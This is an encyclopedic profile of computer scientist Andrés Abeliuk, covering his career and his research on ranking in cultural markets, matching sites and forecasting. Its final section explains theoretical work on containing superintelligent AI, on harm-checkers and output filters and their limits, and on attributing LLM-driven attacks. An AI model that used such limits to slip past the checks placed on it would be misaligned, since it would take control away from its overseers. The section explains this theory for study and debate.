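# Andrés Abeliuk: career, research and published views on artificial intelligence

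## Posts, training and collaborators

Andrés Abeliuk is a Chilean computer scientist, an assistant professor at the Universidad de Chile in Santiago and a researcher at CENIA, Chile's national centre for artificial intelligence. Readers interested in AI risk are most likely to come across his name on *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a twelve-page article published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. In it, he and five co-authors argued that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. They based the argument on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. The University of Chile's *Publications of Andrés Abeliuk by year* lists him fifth of the six authors, after Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian, Antonio Fernández Anta and Lorenzo Coviello and before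 Iyad Rahwan.

The 2021 article is not typical of Abeliuk, whose research is mostly in computational social science, the study of human behaviour with large data sets, mathematical models and simulation. It is the only one about superintelligence among the 25 publications in *Andrés Jonathan Abeliuk Kimelman*, his profile at ANID, Chile's state research agency. The others cover online popularity, bias on Twitter, geopolitical forecasting, the matching of romantic partners and food sharing among hunter-gatherers. On his own site, Abeliuk says he studies "the societal impact of algorithms" and aims for fairer and more efficient "social computing systems", a term that covers most settings where software and crowds of people affect each other. He does not mention AI risk there. The ANID profile includes complexity theory among his research areas, so he had at least some familiarity with the mathematics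 of the 2021 article.

ANID's account of the career and his own agree on the order of the posts and disagree on many of the dates.

| Stage | ANID | Abeliuk's site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering degree, Universidad de Chile | 2011 | 2012 |
| Software engineer, Foris | 2011–2013 | no entry |
| Computer science, University of Melbourne | 2014 and 2017 | PhD, 2013–2017 |
| Postdoc, MIT | 2016–2017 | 2017–2019 |
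| Research scientist, University of Southern California | 2018–2021 | 2019–2021 |
| Assistant professor, Universidad de Chile | since 2021 | since 2021 |

### Santiago and Melbourne

Abeliuk's first degree was in *ingeniería civil en computación*. In Chile, "civil" marks a full professional engineering degree rather than civil engineering. The difference between 2011 and 2012 may only reflect the usual wait between finishing the work and receiving the title, which would also fit with a job that began in 2011. His supervisor was Gonzalo Navarro, a data structures specialist at the same university, and they worked together on compressed indexes for searching biological sequences.

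Two papers in ANID's list belong to that work, *Practical compressed suffix trees* and *Compressed Suffix Trees for Repetitive Texts*. A suffix tree is an index of every possible ending of a text. With one in memory, a program can find any string of characters in a time that depends on the length of the string and hardly at all on the length of the text. But an ordinary suffix tree takes up many times the space of the text, which is a problem for a genome with billions of letters. A compressed suffix tree answers the same queries from a much smaller structure, though more slowly. The variant for repetitive texts takes advantage of repetition in collections such as the genomes of a thousand people, which are nearly identical.

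Abeliuk worked full time as a software engineer at Foris in Santiago from 2011 to 2013, according to ANID's dates. He then moved to Australia and changed subjects.

Abeliuk took his doctorate at the University of Melbourne under Pascal Van Hentenryck and Gerardo Berbeglia. Van Hentenryck had been a professor of computer science at Brown University for about twenty years and, according to The Conversation's *Pascal Van Hentenryck*, led an optimisation research group of about 70 people at National ICT Australia, a government-funded computing research centre. Optimisation means finding the best choice among many that satisfy given constraints. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (2015), which Abeliuk wrote with Berbeglia and colleagues, lists his affiliations as both the Optimization Research Group and Melbourne's engineering school.

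Abeliuk's doctorate is officially in computer science, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Andrés Abeliuk*, puts the thesis under operations research and mathematical programming, the mathematics of deciding how best to use limited means. The thesis, *On the Predictability and Efficiency of Cultural Markets with Social influence and Position Biases*, is about cultural markets, which are markets for things like songs or news stories. Social influence is the effect on a person's choice of seeing what others have chosen or rated, and position bias is the tendency to pick items because of where they appear in a list. Although it came from an optimisation group, the thesis was already about how crowds behave on a website and what the site's owner could do to improve the result.

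Sources differ on when he finished his doctorate. The Genealogy Project, ANID and his own site list 2017, but his biography from the Chilean edition of the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science (SICSS), where he taught in January 2025, lists 2016. ANID's dates also place him at MIT by 2016, a year before the doctorate. The likeliest explanation is that he completed the thesis in 2016, left for MIT, and received the degree the following year. This is a guess, but it fits three of the four records, and his own site could be using the date of the formal award. ANID also has a 2014 entry for Melbourne that doesn't name a degree, which could be a master's or a stage of the doctorate.

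### MIT and Southern California

Abeliuk held his postdoctoral post in the Scalable Cooperation group at the MIT Media Lab, under Iyad Rahwan, later the last-named author of the superintelligence article. He continued his Melbourne research there. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, which he published with Berbeglia and colleagues in 2017, reported an experiment with a market of science stories. Its title page lists him at both the Media Lab and Data61, the Australian body that had absorbed National ICT Australia. By then Van Hentenryck had moved to the University of Michigan.

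The same title page lists Kristina Lerman, of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California (USC). Abeliuk's next job was at that institute, so Lerman was his co-author before she was his colleague. Both accounts of his career call the job "research scientist", which in an American laboratory is normally a staff position, so it would be wrong to call it a second consecutive postdoc.

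The two accounts conflict about 2018. ANID lists him as full time at USC that year, while his own site lists him at MIT until 2019. The discrepancy mainly affects which institution can claim his papers from those two years. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, which ANID lists, dates from about this time.

His work at USC included four papers with Lerman, published between 2020 and 2022, three of them also with Emilio Ferrara. They cover how well one can predict a system from partial observations, bias in what Twitter's algorithm shows people, the topics on which partisans diverge, and simulations of whole social networks. In Melbourne he had designed markets, in theory and in experiments, and studied how to run them well, while at USC he mostly measured existing platforms, owned by others, from the outside. He has continued both kinds of work since.

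### Santiago again, and CENIA

Abeliuk returned to the Universidad de Chile in 2021 as an assistant professor, the rank below associate and full professor. He still held that rank in 2026, when the university's voter roll for the election of a dean listed him as *profesor asistente* in computer science.

Abeliuk's second affiliation, with the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), is newer than most of his work. According to RedCLARA's *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* (2025), the centre grew out of the national AI policy that Chile adopted in 2021. Soto directs the centre, and four universities sponsor it, including the Universidad de Chile. A state fact sheet on CENIA from December 2024 lists more than 150 staff and describes its work as research, technology transfer to companies and public education. The centre also produces an index that compares the state of AI across Latin American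 countries.

CENIA has five lines of research. Four are about techniques: deep learning for images and language, neuro-symbolic AI (which joins neural networks to explicit logical rules), brain-inspired AI, and machine learning that takes the laws of physics into account. The fifth, human-centred AI, is Abeliuk's. CENIA's *Memoria Anual 2024* (2025) reports 94 indexed publications for the five lines combined.

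CENIA says its human-centred line applies AI to social problems, studies AI's effects on society and how to reduce the harm, and designs tools that are open to everyone. This description covers social harm in a broad sense and doesn't mention systems escaping control, so it doesn't support inferring from the 2021 article that Abeliuk's work at CENIA is on AI safety in that narrower sense.

He is fairly junior within the centre. On its news page, CENIA calls him a "research associate" in a headline and a "young" researcher in the text below. "Young" is more exact, because the fact sheet divides researchers into principal, associate, young and senior, and lists Abeliuk among the thirteen in the "young" group. CENIA says that he "collaborates" in the human-centred line, not that he runs it. The role was last documented in the SICSS biography of January 2025. He probably still holds it, though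 the evidence is indirect. He co-wrote a November 2025 paper with Marcelo Mendoza and Andrés Carvallo, who were both principal researchers at CENIA eleven months earlier.

In 2021 the newspaper *El Mercurio*'s magazine and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez named Abeliuk one of Chile's 100 Young Leaders. He told CENIA that most of his papers were "read almost exclusively by my peers" and that he saw the award as a sign of interest in making the work more visible to the public.

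### Recurring collaborators

As often happens, Abeliuk's supervisors stopped appearing among his co-authors. Neither Van Hentenryck nor Berbeglia is on any of the sixteen papers that the University of Chile lists for him from 2020 to 2026. Lerman and Ferrara do not appear after 2022, about when the last papers begun at USC would have come out.

Chilean colleagues then took their place as Abeliuk's collaborators. Jorge Pérez wrote three papers with him from 2023 and 2024. Francisco Plana joined them on two, one on the hunter-gatherers and one on a quick way to estimate how central a point is in a network. Abeliuk has also worked with Cinthia Sánchez and Bárbara Poblete on sorting messages that people post during disasters, first across languages (2023) and then with large language models (LLMs) (2025). LLMs, such as ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to a prompt.

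LLMs have since come to dominate his publication list. Both 2025 papers involve them, the one on disaster messages and the one with Mendoza and Carvallo, which simulates conversations on social media. So do both 2026 papers listed in the University of Chile's *Publications of Andrés Abeliuk*. He is first author of one, an audit with Vanessa Gaete and Naim Bro of the use of LLMs to imitate answers to opinion surveys. The other, by Manuel Cebrian, Abeliuk and Jan Arne Telle, in that order, is about whether anyone can trace an attack by an LLM back to the model responsible.

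Cebrian is the only collaborator who has worked with Abeliuk at nearly every stage. Cebrian co-wrote the 2015 Melbourne paper on cultural markets and had the same two affiliations as Abeliuk, the optimisation group and the engineering school. Cebrian was not an author on the 2017 experiment, but Abeliuk and colleagues thanked Cebrian for discussions that had improved the design. Cebrian was also a co-author of the 2021 superintelligence article, a 2024 paper on algorithms that match romantic partners (with Iyad Rahwan, Talal Rahwan and Khaled Elbassioni) and the 2026 attribution paper. Between 2015 and 2026, Abeliuk moved from Australia to the United States and then to Chile.

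Abeliuk's co-authors matter when inferring his views on AI risk from his publications. He co-wrote two papers on what is mathematically impossible in controlling or tracing AI systems, both with Cebrian, who is listed before him each time. None of his papers with Lerman or his Chilean colleagues is on this subject. Cebrian seems to have been at least as interested in it as Abeliuk, and possibly more. But an author list doesn't show who had the idea or wrote the proofs, and Abeliuk did return to the subject five years after the first paper.

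## Ranking, matching and prediction under social influence

Abeliuk's doctorate started from a puzzle about hit songs, books and films. They sell many times more than average ones, which suggests that they are much better, yet experts are bad at picking them in advance. In 2006 a group of sociologists offered an explanation, based on an experiment known as MusicLab. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to unknown songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of songs and bands, in random order. Everyone else also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, with the most downloaded at the top. The sociologists divided these people among eight "worlds" that kept separate counts, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

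Songs fared differently from one world to another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere. The gap between hits and flops was also wider than among people who saw no download counts. In their 2015 paper, Abeliuk and colleagues disagreed with the many readers who had concluded that social influence makes cultural markets unpredictable and wasteful. They pointed out that MusicLab showed each song's download count and also ranked songs by it, which in their view put too much emphasis on a number that partly reflects luck.

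### The trial-offer model

The 2015 paper uses a model that Cebrian and others had earlier fitted to the MusicLab data. It describes a trial-offer market, in which a person first tries a product and then decides whether to buy it. (In MusicLab, a download counts as a purchase.) Each song has an appeal A, which is how strongly its name and band attract people who haven't heard it, and a quality q, which is the probability that someone who tries the song buys it. Each place in the list has a visibility v, and D is the number of purchases so far. Without the paper's extra indices for time and ranking, the probability that the next visitor tries song i is

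pᵢ = vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

where vᵢ is the visibility of the place where song i stands, the sum runs over all the songs, and α sets how much appeal counts relative to past purchases. The visitor then buys the song with probability qᵢ. If that happens, Dᵢ goes up by one and the next visitor faces slightly different odds. Social influence in this model changes what people try and has no effect on how much they like it, although the authors say their results also hold if popularity makes a song seem better.

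The site's owner controls only the order of the list. Abeliuk and colleagues proposed a "performance ranking", which keeps re-sorting the list to maximize expected purchases from the next visitor, given by the sum of pᵢqᵢ.

Suppose two songs each have an appeal of 10 and no purchases yet, and their qualities are 0.8 and 0.4. The top place has twice the visibility of the second, and α is 1. With the better song on top, two thirds of visitors try it and one third try the other, which gives (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.67 expected purchases per visitor. The reverse order gives 0.53. If ten people then buy the better song while it is on top, its weight doubles from 10 to 20, four fifths of visitors try it, and expected purchases per visitor rise to 0.72.

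If by chance the first ten purchases all go to the worse song, a popularity ranking moves it to the top and expected purchases fall to 0.48. The performance ranking keeps the better song on top, with expected purchases of 0.60. The popularity ranking also has no way to correct the error, because the worse song now has half the quality of the better one but twice the visibility. Both songs therefore grow at the same proportional rate, and the worse one can stay ahead indefinitely.

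With 50 songs there are more than 10⁶⁴ possible orders, far too many to check. The authors showed that finding the best one reduces to an assignment problem, for which fast algorithms already existed. They also showed that the best order sorts songs by (αAᵢ + Dᵢ)(qᵢ − λ), where λ is the expected number of purchases per visitor. A very popular song of below-average quality therefore belongs at the bottom, because anywhere higher it would draw too many visitors away from better songs.

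Their main theorem is that under the performance ranking, when the site shows purchase counts, expected purchases never fall from one visitor to the next. In the two-song example, they rise from 0.6667 for the first visitor to 0.6700 for the second, averaged over everything the first visitor might do. Better songs collect purchases faster, and those purchases then attract more trials. If the site hides the counts, one visitor's actions don't affect the next, so expected purchases stay constant. The performance ranking with counts therefore produces more expected purchases than any ranking without them. The proof assumes that the site knows every song's true quality.

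### Simulations, ranking by quality and choosing what to show

Abeliuk and colleagues dropped that assumption in their simulations. They ran 400 simulations, each with 50 songs and 20,000 trials. Their software estimated each song's quality from ten initial trials and updated the estimate as more trials came in. They used MusicLab's measure of unpredictability, the average difference in a song's market share between two runs.

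When appeal and quality were unrelated, the performance ranking produced almost no unpredictability. The best song always won, with about ten times as many purchases as the others. Under the popularity ranking, the best song sold very little in some runs. The authors then tested a deliberately unfavorable case in which the best songs had the least appealing names. The performance ranking still led to more purchases than the popularity ranking, but the winner varied among the four best songs. The performance ranking also made success more unequal, because most of its advantage came from concentrating purchases on a blockbuster.

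In *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* (2016), Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues then studied a simpler policy, the "quality ranking", which sorts products by estimated quality alone. They proved that social influence always makes this market more efficient and that, with probability one, the best product ends up with a monopoly. The two-song example suggests why, because the better song also gets the better place. Its growth rate is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, against 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the other song, so it eventually takes the lead even if it starts behind.

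The 2015 paper warned that a good song with poor appeal could lose to a worse one. In the example, the worse song would sell faster at first, even from second place, if its appeal were 50. But appeal is fixed while purchases accumulate, and a companion paper from 2016 proved that under the performance ranking, too, the best product wins in the long run. When the leading songs are close in quality, this can take more than 20,000 trials, as the hostile case showed.

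A monopoly for the best product may be less desirable in a real market, where people have different tastes and one blockbuster might not serve them well. In the model, each product has a single quality that is the same for every visitor, so nothing is lost when everyone ends up with the same song.

Assortment optimisation is the related problem of choosing which products to show. Hiding the worse song in the example would raise expected purchases to 0.8, since every visitor would have to try the better one. But real customers can walk away, and a shorter list makes that more likely. *Optimizing Expected Profit in a Multinomial Logit Model with Position Bias* (2014) deals with this trade-off in the multinomial logit model, a standard model in which the chance of choosing an option is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all options, usually including buying nothing. It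 proves that an algorithm can find the best selection and positions in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the number of products. Abeliuk, Berbeglia, Cebrian and Van Hentenryck published a version in the journal *4OR* in 2016. Researchers still cite it, most recently in *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026), which is about learning the effects of position from data.

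### The experiment with science stories

The earlier work was theory and simulation. In the 2017 experiment, Abeliuk and colleagues tested the quality ranking on people. They recruited 1,621 unpaid volunteers through Google advertisements and showed them ten stories from *Science* magazine's lists of breakthroughs for 2013 and 2014. Each participant picked one story, read it and chose whether to recommend it. They defined a story's quality as its conversion rate, the share of its readers who recommended it.

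The team compared four policies, running each in four separate worlds of about 100 people. Where the site displayed social signals, it used bars to show how many recommendations each story had relative to the most recommended one. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality. It is 0 when all stories do equally well and approaches 1 as success concentrates in a single story.

| Order of stories | Bars shown | Participants | Top story's average share | Gini coefficient |
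| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity | yes | 407 | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality | yes | 406 | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality | no | 407 | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | no | 401 | 19% | 0.35 |

Under the popularity ranking, a different story won in each of the four worlds. In two of them, the winner was a low-quality story that had been the first one recommended. Under the quality ranking with bars, the same two stories, one about sleep and one about chips that mimic the brain, took the top places in all four worlds. Their quality was similar, so it mattered little which of them won. Outcomes were significantly more predictable under the quality ranking with bars than under the popularity ranking (p < 0.01).

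The authors also concluded that the quality ranking with bars was about as predictable as the policies without them, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found no significant difference from the quality ranking without bars (p = 0.20) or from random order (p = 0.066). However, they had only four worlds per policy, and by their own calculation they would have needed 50 to detect a gap of the size they saw in the first comparison and 16 in the second. The p-values may also be too low, because the test compared sets of pairs of worlds. Four worlds make six pairs, and each world appears in three of them, so the pairs are not independent.

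A story's conversion rate didn't vary detectably with its place in the list or with the policy, which supports the model's assumption that position and popularity affect what people try but not what they think of it afterwards. However, the stories averaged about 160 readers each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) summarises the experiment as showing that ranking affects unpredictability more than social influence does. It also discusses another MusicLab-style experiment, with ten songs, that found no effect of social influence. It attributes this to the short list, since participants could try every song and didn't need to follow the crowd. Abeliuk's experiment also had only ten items, but participants were asked to read just one, so the crowd's opinion was still useful.

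### What happens when the quality estimates are wrong

The performance ranking needs good estimates of every product's quality and appeal and of every position's visibility. The quality ranking needs only estimates of quality, which is why the team chose it for the experiment. But if a site puts the two songs in the example in the wrong order, it sells 0.53 per visitor instead of 0.67, and the lower-quality song starts to accumulate purchases. Some errors correct themselves, because a song at the top gets enough trials to soon reveal its true conversion rate. The error is harder to correct when a good song has a few unlucky trials early on, because its low position brings few new ones.

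The experiment avoided most of this problem by pooling the data from all sixteen worlds to estimate quality. Each world had about ten readers per story. By a rough calculation, with conversion rates of roughly 0.35 to 0.50, ten readers give a standard error of about 0.16, which is as large as the gap between the best story and the worst. Pooling cuts the error to about 0.04 by the end. A single world of 100 people, sorting stories on its own data, would have ranked them mostly by chance.

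Pooling also meant that every quality-ranked world showed the same order at any given moment, while each popularity-ranked world followed its own history. Part of the gain in predictability must come from this, and the experiment can't separate that part from the gain due to ranking by quality. The authors acknowledged that a real site has only one world to learn from and that past popularity could bias its estimates of quality. But a real site usually has far more than 100 visitors. The experiment arguably shows what a site could do with good estimates, but not how easily it could get them.

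### Moral judgements, dating sites and missing data

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2018), which Abeliuk worked on at MIT as third of seven authors, models moral choices using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model gives each outcome a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as how many of those spared are young, old or doctors. The larger the difference in score between swerving and staying on course, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring option. Each person has their own weights, but the model treats them as variations around a group norm, so it can predict someone's choices reasonably well from a few answers and what it has learned about the group. The team tested it on data from 10,000 respondents, using eight answers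 from each sampled person to predict five more. Its accuracy improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, while a version without the group norm didn't improve. People also took longer over dilemmas where the model gave the two options similar scores. The paper doesn't address how to combine different people's values into one rule for a car.

A dating site's interests conflict with those of its users, because it loses customers when it finds them lasting partners. In *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2024) asked how much users can lose if the site matches them so as to maximise return visits. They assumed that users never return after a useless match or a perfect one, so the site does best with matches in between. The "price of anarchy", a term from game theory, is the users' total benefit under the site's selfish matching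 divided by their benefit under the best possible matching, in the worst case over all possible preferences. A value of 1 means no loss. The researchers proved that the price of anarchy stays above a fixed number that depends on how users' chance of returning varies with the quality of their match, and not on how many users there are.

In their 2019 preprint, Abeliuk and colleagues work out the case where a match of value u brings the user back with probability u(1 − u). The bound is 0.1815, so users always get at least 18% of the possible benefit. The authors called their results optimistic, but under this bound users could still lose most of the benefit. The true worst case for this curve can't be better than 50%, because a site that could give everyone a perfect match would maximise return visits by delivering half that value. Competition helps users in the model, because the selfish strategy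 approaches giving everyone the best match as dissatisfied users become less likely to return from a rival site.

The preprint also reports an experiment in which slot machines represented partners. In each of ten rounds, players could keep their machine, ask for another or leave with a fixed payment of 6 cents for each unplayed round. Players asked for a new machine at least 50% more often under the selfish algorithm than under the fair one, and they earned less than they would have under random assignment. When good machines were scarce, players earned on average exactly what they would have got by leaving at the start. The algorithm had no information about that payment but had learned from players' clicks how little it could offer. The experiment included no competing matching service, so the claim about competition rests on the theory and a numerical example.

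At USC, Abeliuk turned to the limits of forecasting. In *Predictability limit of partially observed systems*, Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasts are affected when only some events are observed, as with a 10% sample of tweets or a count of flu cases that misses people who never saw a doctor. They assumed that each event has the same independent chance p of being observed. Such sampling adds noise that is unrelated from one day to the next, which weakens the autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own past) that forecasts rely on. In their formula, the autocorrelation is multiplied by Var / (Var + E(1 − p)/p), where E and Var are the mean and variance of the true counts. For a hashtag with 100 posts a day on average and a standard deviation of 30, a 10% sample halves the autocorrelation and a 1% sample leaves about a twelfth of it. The formula fitted data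 on eight diseases in US states and on 100 popular Twitter hashtags.

The authors also said that outside information can't fully make up for the loss, but their evidence is mixed. They proved that the covariance between the observed counts and any outside signal falls in proportion to p, the share of events observed. But a sample of a tenth of the cases gives counts a tenth of the size, so some of that fall is only a change of scale. Correlation, which corrects for scale, didn't fall between flu cases and Google Flu Trends, an estimate of flu activity from web searches. It did fall between the prices of some cryptocurrencies and developers' interest in related software projects, where the counts varied little relative to their mean. The loss is therefore worst for steady, low-volume activity and can be negligible for something as volatile as a flu season. The theorem covers only events that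 go missing at random, so it doesn't apply to cases like censorship, where someone chooses what to delete.

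## Two impossibility results about AI: containment and attribution

Abeliuk's two papers on the limits of controlling and tracing AI both rely on theorems about worst cases. The proofs are short, and readers can disagree mainly about how much the theorems matter for real systems.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), the older paper, appeared as a preprint while Abeliuk was still at Melbourne. The journal version, published under the same title (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), contains the same proof, with somewhat more cautious claims around it.

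### The halting problem and the containment proof

The proof depends on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so the algorithm can't exist. Turing's result only rules out a method that never fails, and many individual programs are easy to predict.

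Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a perfect harm-checker, which takes a program and its input and determines whether running it would harm humans. A control function then blocks the program if it would cause harm and runs it otherwise. They called the whole task the containment problem.

They then described a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, when it finishes, carries out an explicitly harmful action. The computation itself can't hurt anyone because it has no contact with the outside world, so the combined program does harm if and only if the computation stops. A perfect harm-checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given computation stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for all computations.

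For example, the computation could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop only if it finds one. A correct verdict on the combined program would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that no such number exists.

This theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, the authors assumed that a superintelligence can run any program and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They reasoned that this must be so because a superintelligence and the world it deals with are arbitrarily complex. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, apart from memory limits, and Turing pointed out that a person with paper, a pencil and a rubber can too.

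But the assumption is only that a machine could run any calculation, while the proof needs a machine that would run whatever it was given and then do harm. A machine with that ability could still be easy to check if nothing in its code ever triggers the harmful operation. The result therefore covers such machines as a class and leaves open whether someone could verify a particular one.

The paper also uses Rice's theorem, a more general result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does, meaning a question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca and colleagues stated the theorem for any property of a program, which is too broad, since anyone can check whether a program is longer than 100 lines. They inferred that people may not know when a superintelligent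 machine has arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is one of the properties the theorem covers. That inference seems weak to the extent that people judge a machine by testing it, which doesn't require a method that works for every program.

### What counts as containment

The theorem rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. By the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if the control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and "allows it otherwise". A checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless would never let a harmful one through, but it fails the definition because it also blocks some harmless ones. Many compilers, the tools that translate source code for a computer, do something similar when they check that a program uses its data consistently. Programmers accept that these compilers reject some programs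 that would have run correctly.

Safety alone is therefore easy to achieve by blocking everything. Getting useful work out of the machine safely is much harder, and the theorem does not establish how many useful programs a cautious checker would have to block. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that the most secure method could make the AI useless.

In the journal version, but not the preprint, the authors conceded that people deal with other unsolvable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate answers. For containment, they wrote, this would leave at best an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They didn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, although a cautious checker could make all of its errors false alarms. An error rate is also an average over many programs, so a low rate offers little assurance if the one program that matters is unusually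 hard to analyse.

The authors also changed the wording of the abstract. In 2016 they argued that "such containment" is impossible in principle, and in 2021 that "total containment" is. They also admitted in 2021 that computability theory can't settle whether a superintelligence could be safe for practical purposes, as smartphones are. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, omitted these qualifications and presented the result as a proof that controlling a superintelligent AI is fundamentally impossible.

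### The Cambridge reply

The press coverage prompted a reply in February 2021 from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem, whose core it traces to Rice, but disputes that a result about arbitrary programs applies to a particular AI. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers regularly prove things about particular programs, including whole operating systems.

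In the containment paper, Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 candidates at one small size, called five states, were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that size with a computer-checked proof. Its members did so by studying the programs of that size in detail, without a general method.

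CSER mainly objected to the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Engineers could in principle build a superintelligence that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. CSER also doubted that a system that systematically ran arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this in a passage already in the 2016 preprint. They acknowledged the successes of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, but said it works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", as in train scheduling. A superintelligence, they argued, would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They thought this was unavoidable for a machine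 meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

This is a claim about engineering, and the theorem doesn't support it. A general-purpose language doesn't prevent verification, since engineers have verified an operating system kernel written in one. The open-ended input is a more serious difficulty. Verification would also require a definition of "harm" precise enough to use in a proof, which the containment proof assumes.

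CSER seems right that the theorem leaves room for verified AI, superintelligent or otherwise, but it gave no example of a verified system that acts freely in the world. It also conceded that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice even when they are predictable in principle, and called this a great potential source of risk.

### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues developed an idea similar to CSER's in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They agreed that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning its outputs always meet some stated standard. They proposed building AI systems that always stop, so that the question at least becomes decidable.

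A basic neural network already has this property, because it does a fixed number of calculations for each input. In principle, one could check the output for every possible input, but there are far too many inputs. A prompt of only 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, which allows about 10³⁰¹ inputs. The same difficulty is the answer to a common objection to the containment proof, that the halting problem is solvable for real computers because their memory is finite. Melo and colleagues point out that a computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

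They therefore preferred a filter. When the network finishes, a second program, the "judge", examines the output and replaces it with a safe default if it is unacceptable. The judge doesn't have to predict what the network will do, because it looks only at an output that already exists. The filter is in effect the cautious checker applied to one output at a time, and its reliability depends on the judge's. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. When the output is itself a program for somebody to run, the original harming problem returns, and the judge can be safe only by rejecting programs it can't verify.

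AI agents add a further difficulty because they work in a loop, with each output leading to another step. The whole system may never stop, even if every step does. Melo and colleagues suggested a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps. They described their article as a restatement of established theorems, and said that guaranteeing a system will halt makes it possible to check whether the system is aligned, but does not make it aligned. This claim is more modest than their title, but it shows that the containment theorem does not apply to a system designed from the start to be checkable.

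### Tracing text to a model

Abeliuk's other impossibility paper is about whether an investigator can tell from the text used in a cyberattack or disinformation campaign which LLM produced it. Cebrian and Telle (2024) argued in a short preprint, *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, that certainty is impossible under mild assumptions. Abeliuk joined them later, and Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026) published a much longer version under the same title in *PLOS Complex Systems*.

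They used a criterion called identification in the limit, which E. M. Gold introduced in 1967 to study how languages can be learned from examples. A learner knows the list of candidate sources and sees an endless sequence of strings from one of them. Every string the source can produce eventually appears, in any order. The learner guesses the source after each string. To meet the criterion, it must reach a point after which every guess is correct, whichever candidate is the source and whatever order the strings appear in.

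The paper covers four cases, according to whether the list of candidates is finite and whether the sources have probabilities.

| Candidates | Each source is just a set of possible strings | Each source also gives its strings probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinitely many | Identification can fail | Identification can fail |
| Finitely many | Identification always possible | Identification can fail, even with two sources |

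An infinite list of sources causes trouble even in a simple example where every string is made only of the letter x. The first source produces strings of up to one letter, the second up to two, the third up to three, and so on. One more source produces strings of every length. If the longest string so far has seven letters, it could have come from the seven-letter source or from the unlimited one. If the true source is unlimited, a learner who always guesses the smallest source that fits will never settle on an answer. The learner could instead settle on the unlimited source at some point, but that guess will be wrong if the strings then stop getting longer.

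With a finite list this can't happen, because for each source there is a finite set of strings that rules out every smaller candidate. But an infinite list doesn't always prevent identification. Without the unlimited source, the learner in the example could go by the longest string seen so far and would eventually be right. Cebrian and Telle go too far when they conclude, in a revision of their preprint, that no general method can work whenever the number of candidate models is unbounded.

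To apply the infinite case to LLMs, the authors assumed that fine-tuning (further training on new data) can make a model lose some of its outputs while keeping any chosen finite set of others. This doesn't fit real LLMs very well, because they normally give every possible continuation of a text some probability, however tiny, so fine-tuning mostly changes how likely an output is. The case of finitely many sources with probabilities is therefore the closest to reality, and the paper's new theorem is about that case.

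The proof uses two sources, both of which can produce every string of x's. The shortest string, "x", has probability 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 under the first source and 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 under the second. For "xx" the probabilities are 3/8 and 1/8, and the source with the higher probability keeps alternating as the strings get longer. If an adversary presents the strings in order of length, the sequence is the same for both sources, so the learner must make the same guesses in both cases and can be right in at most one.

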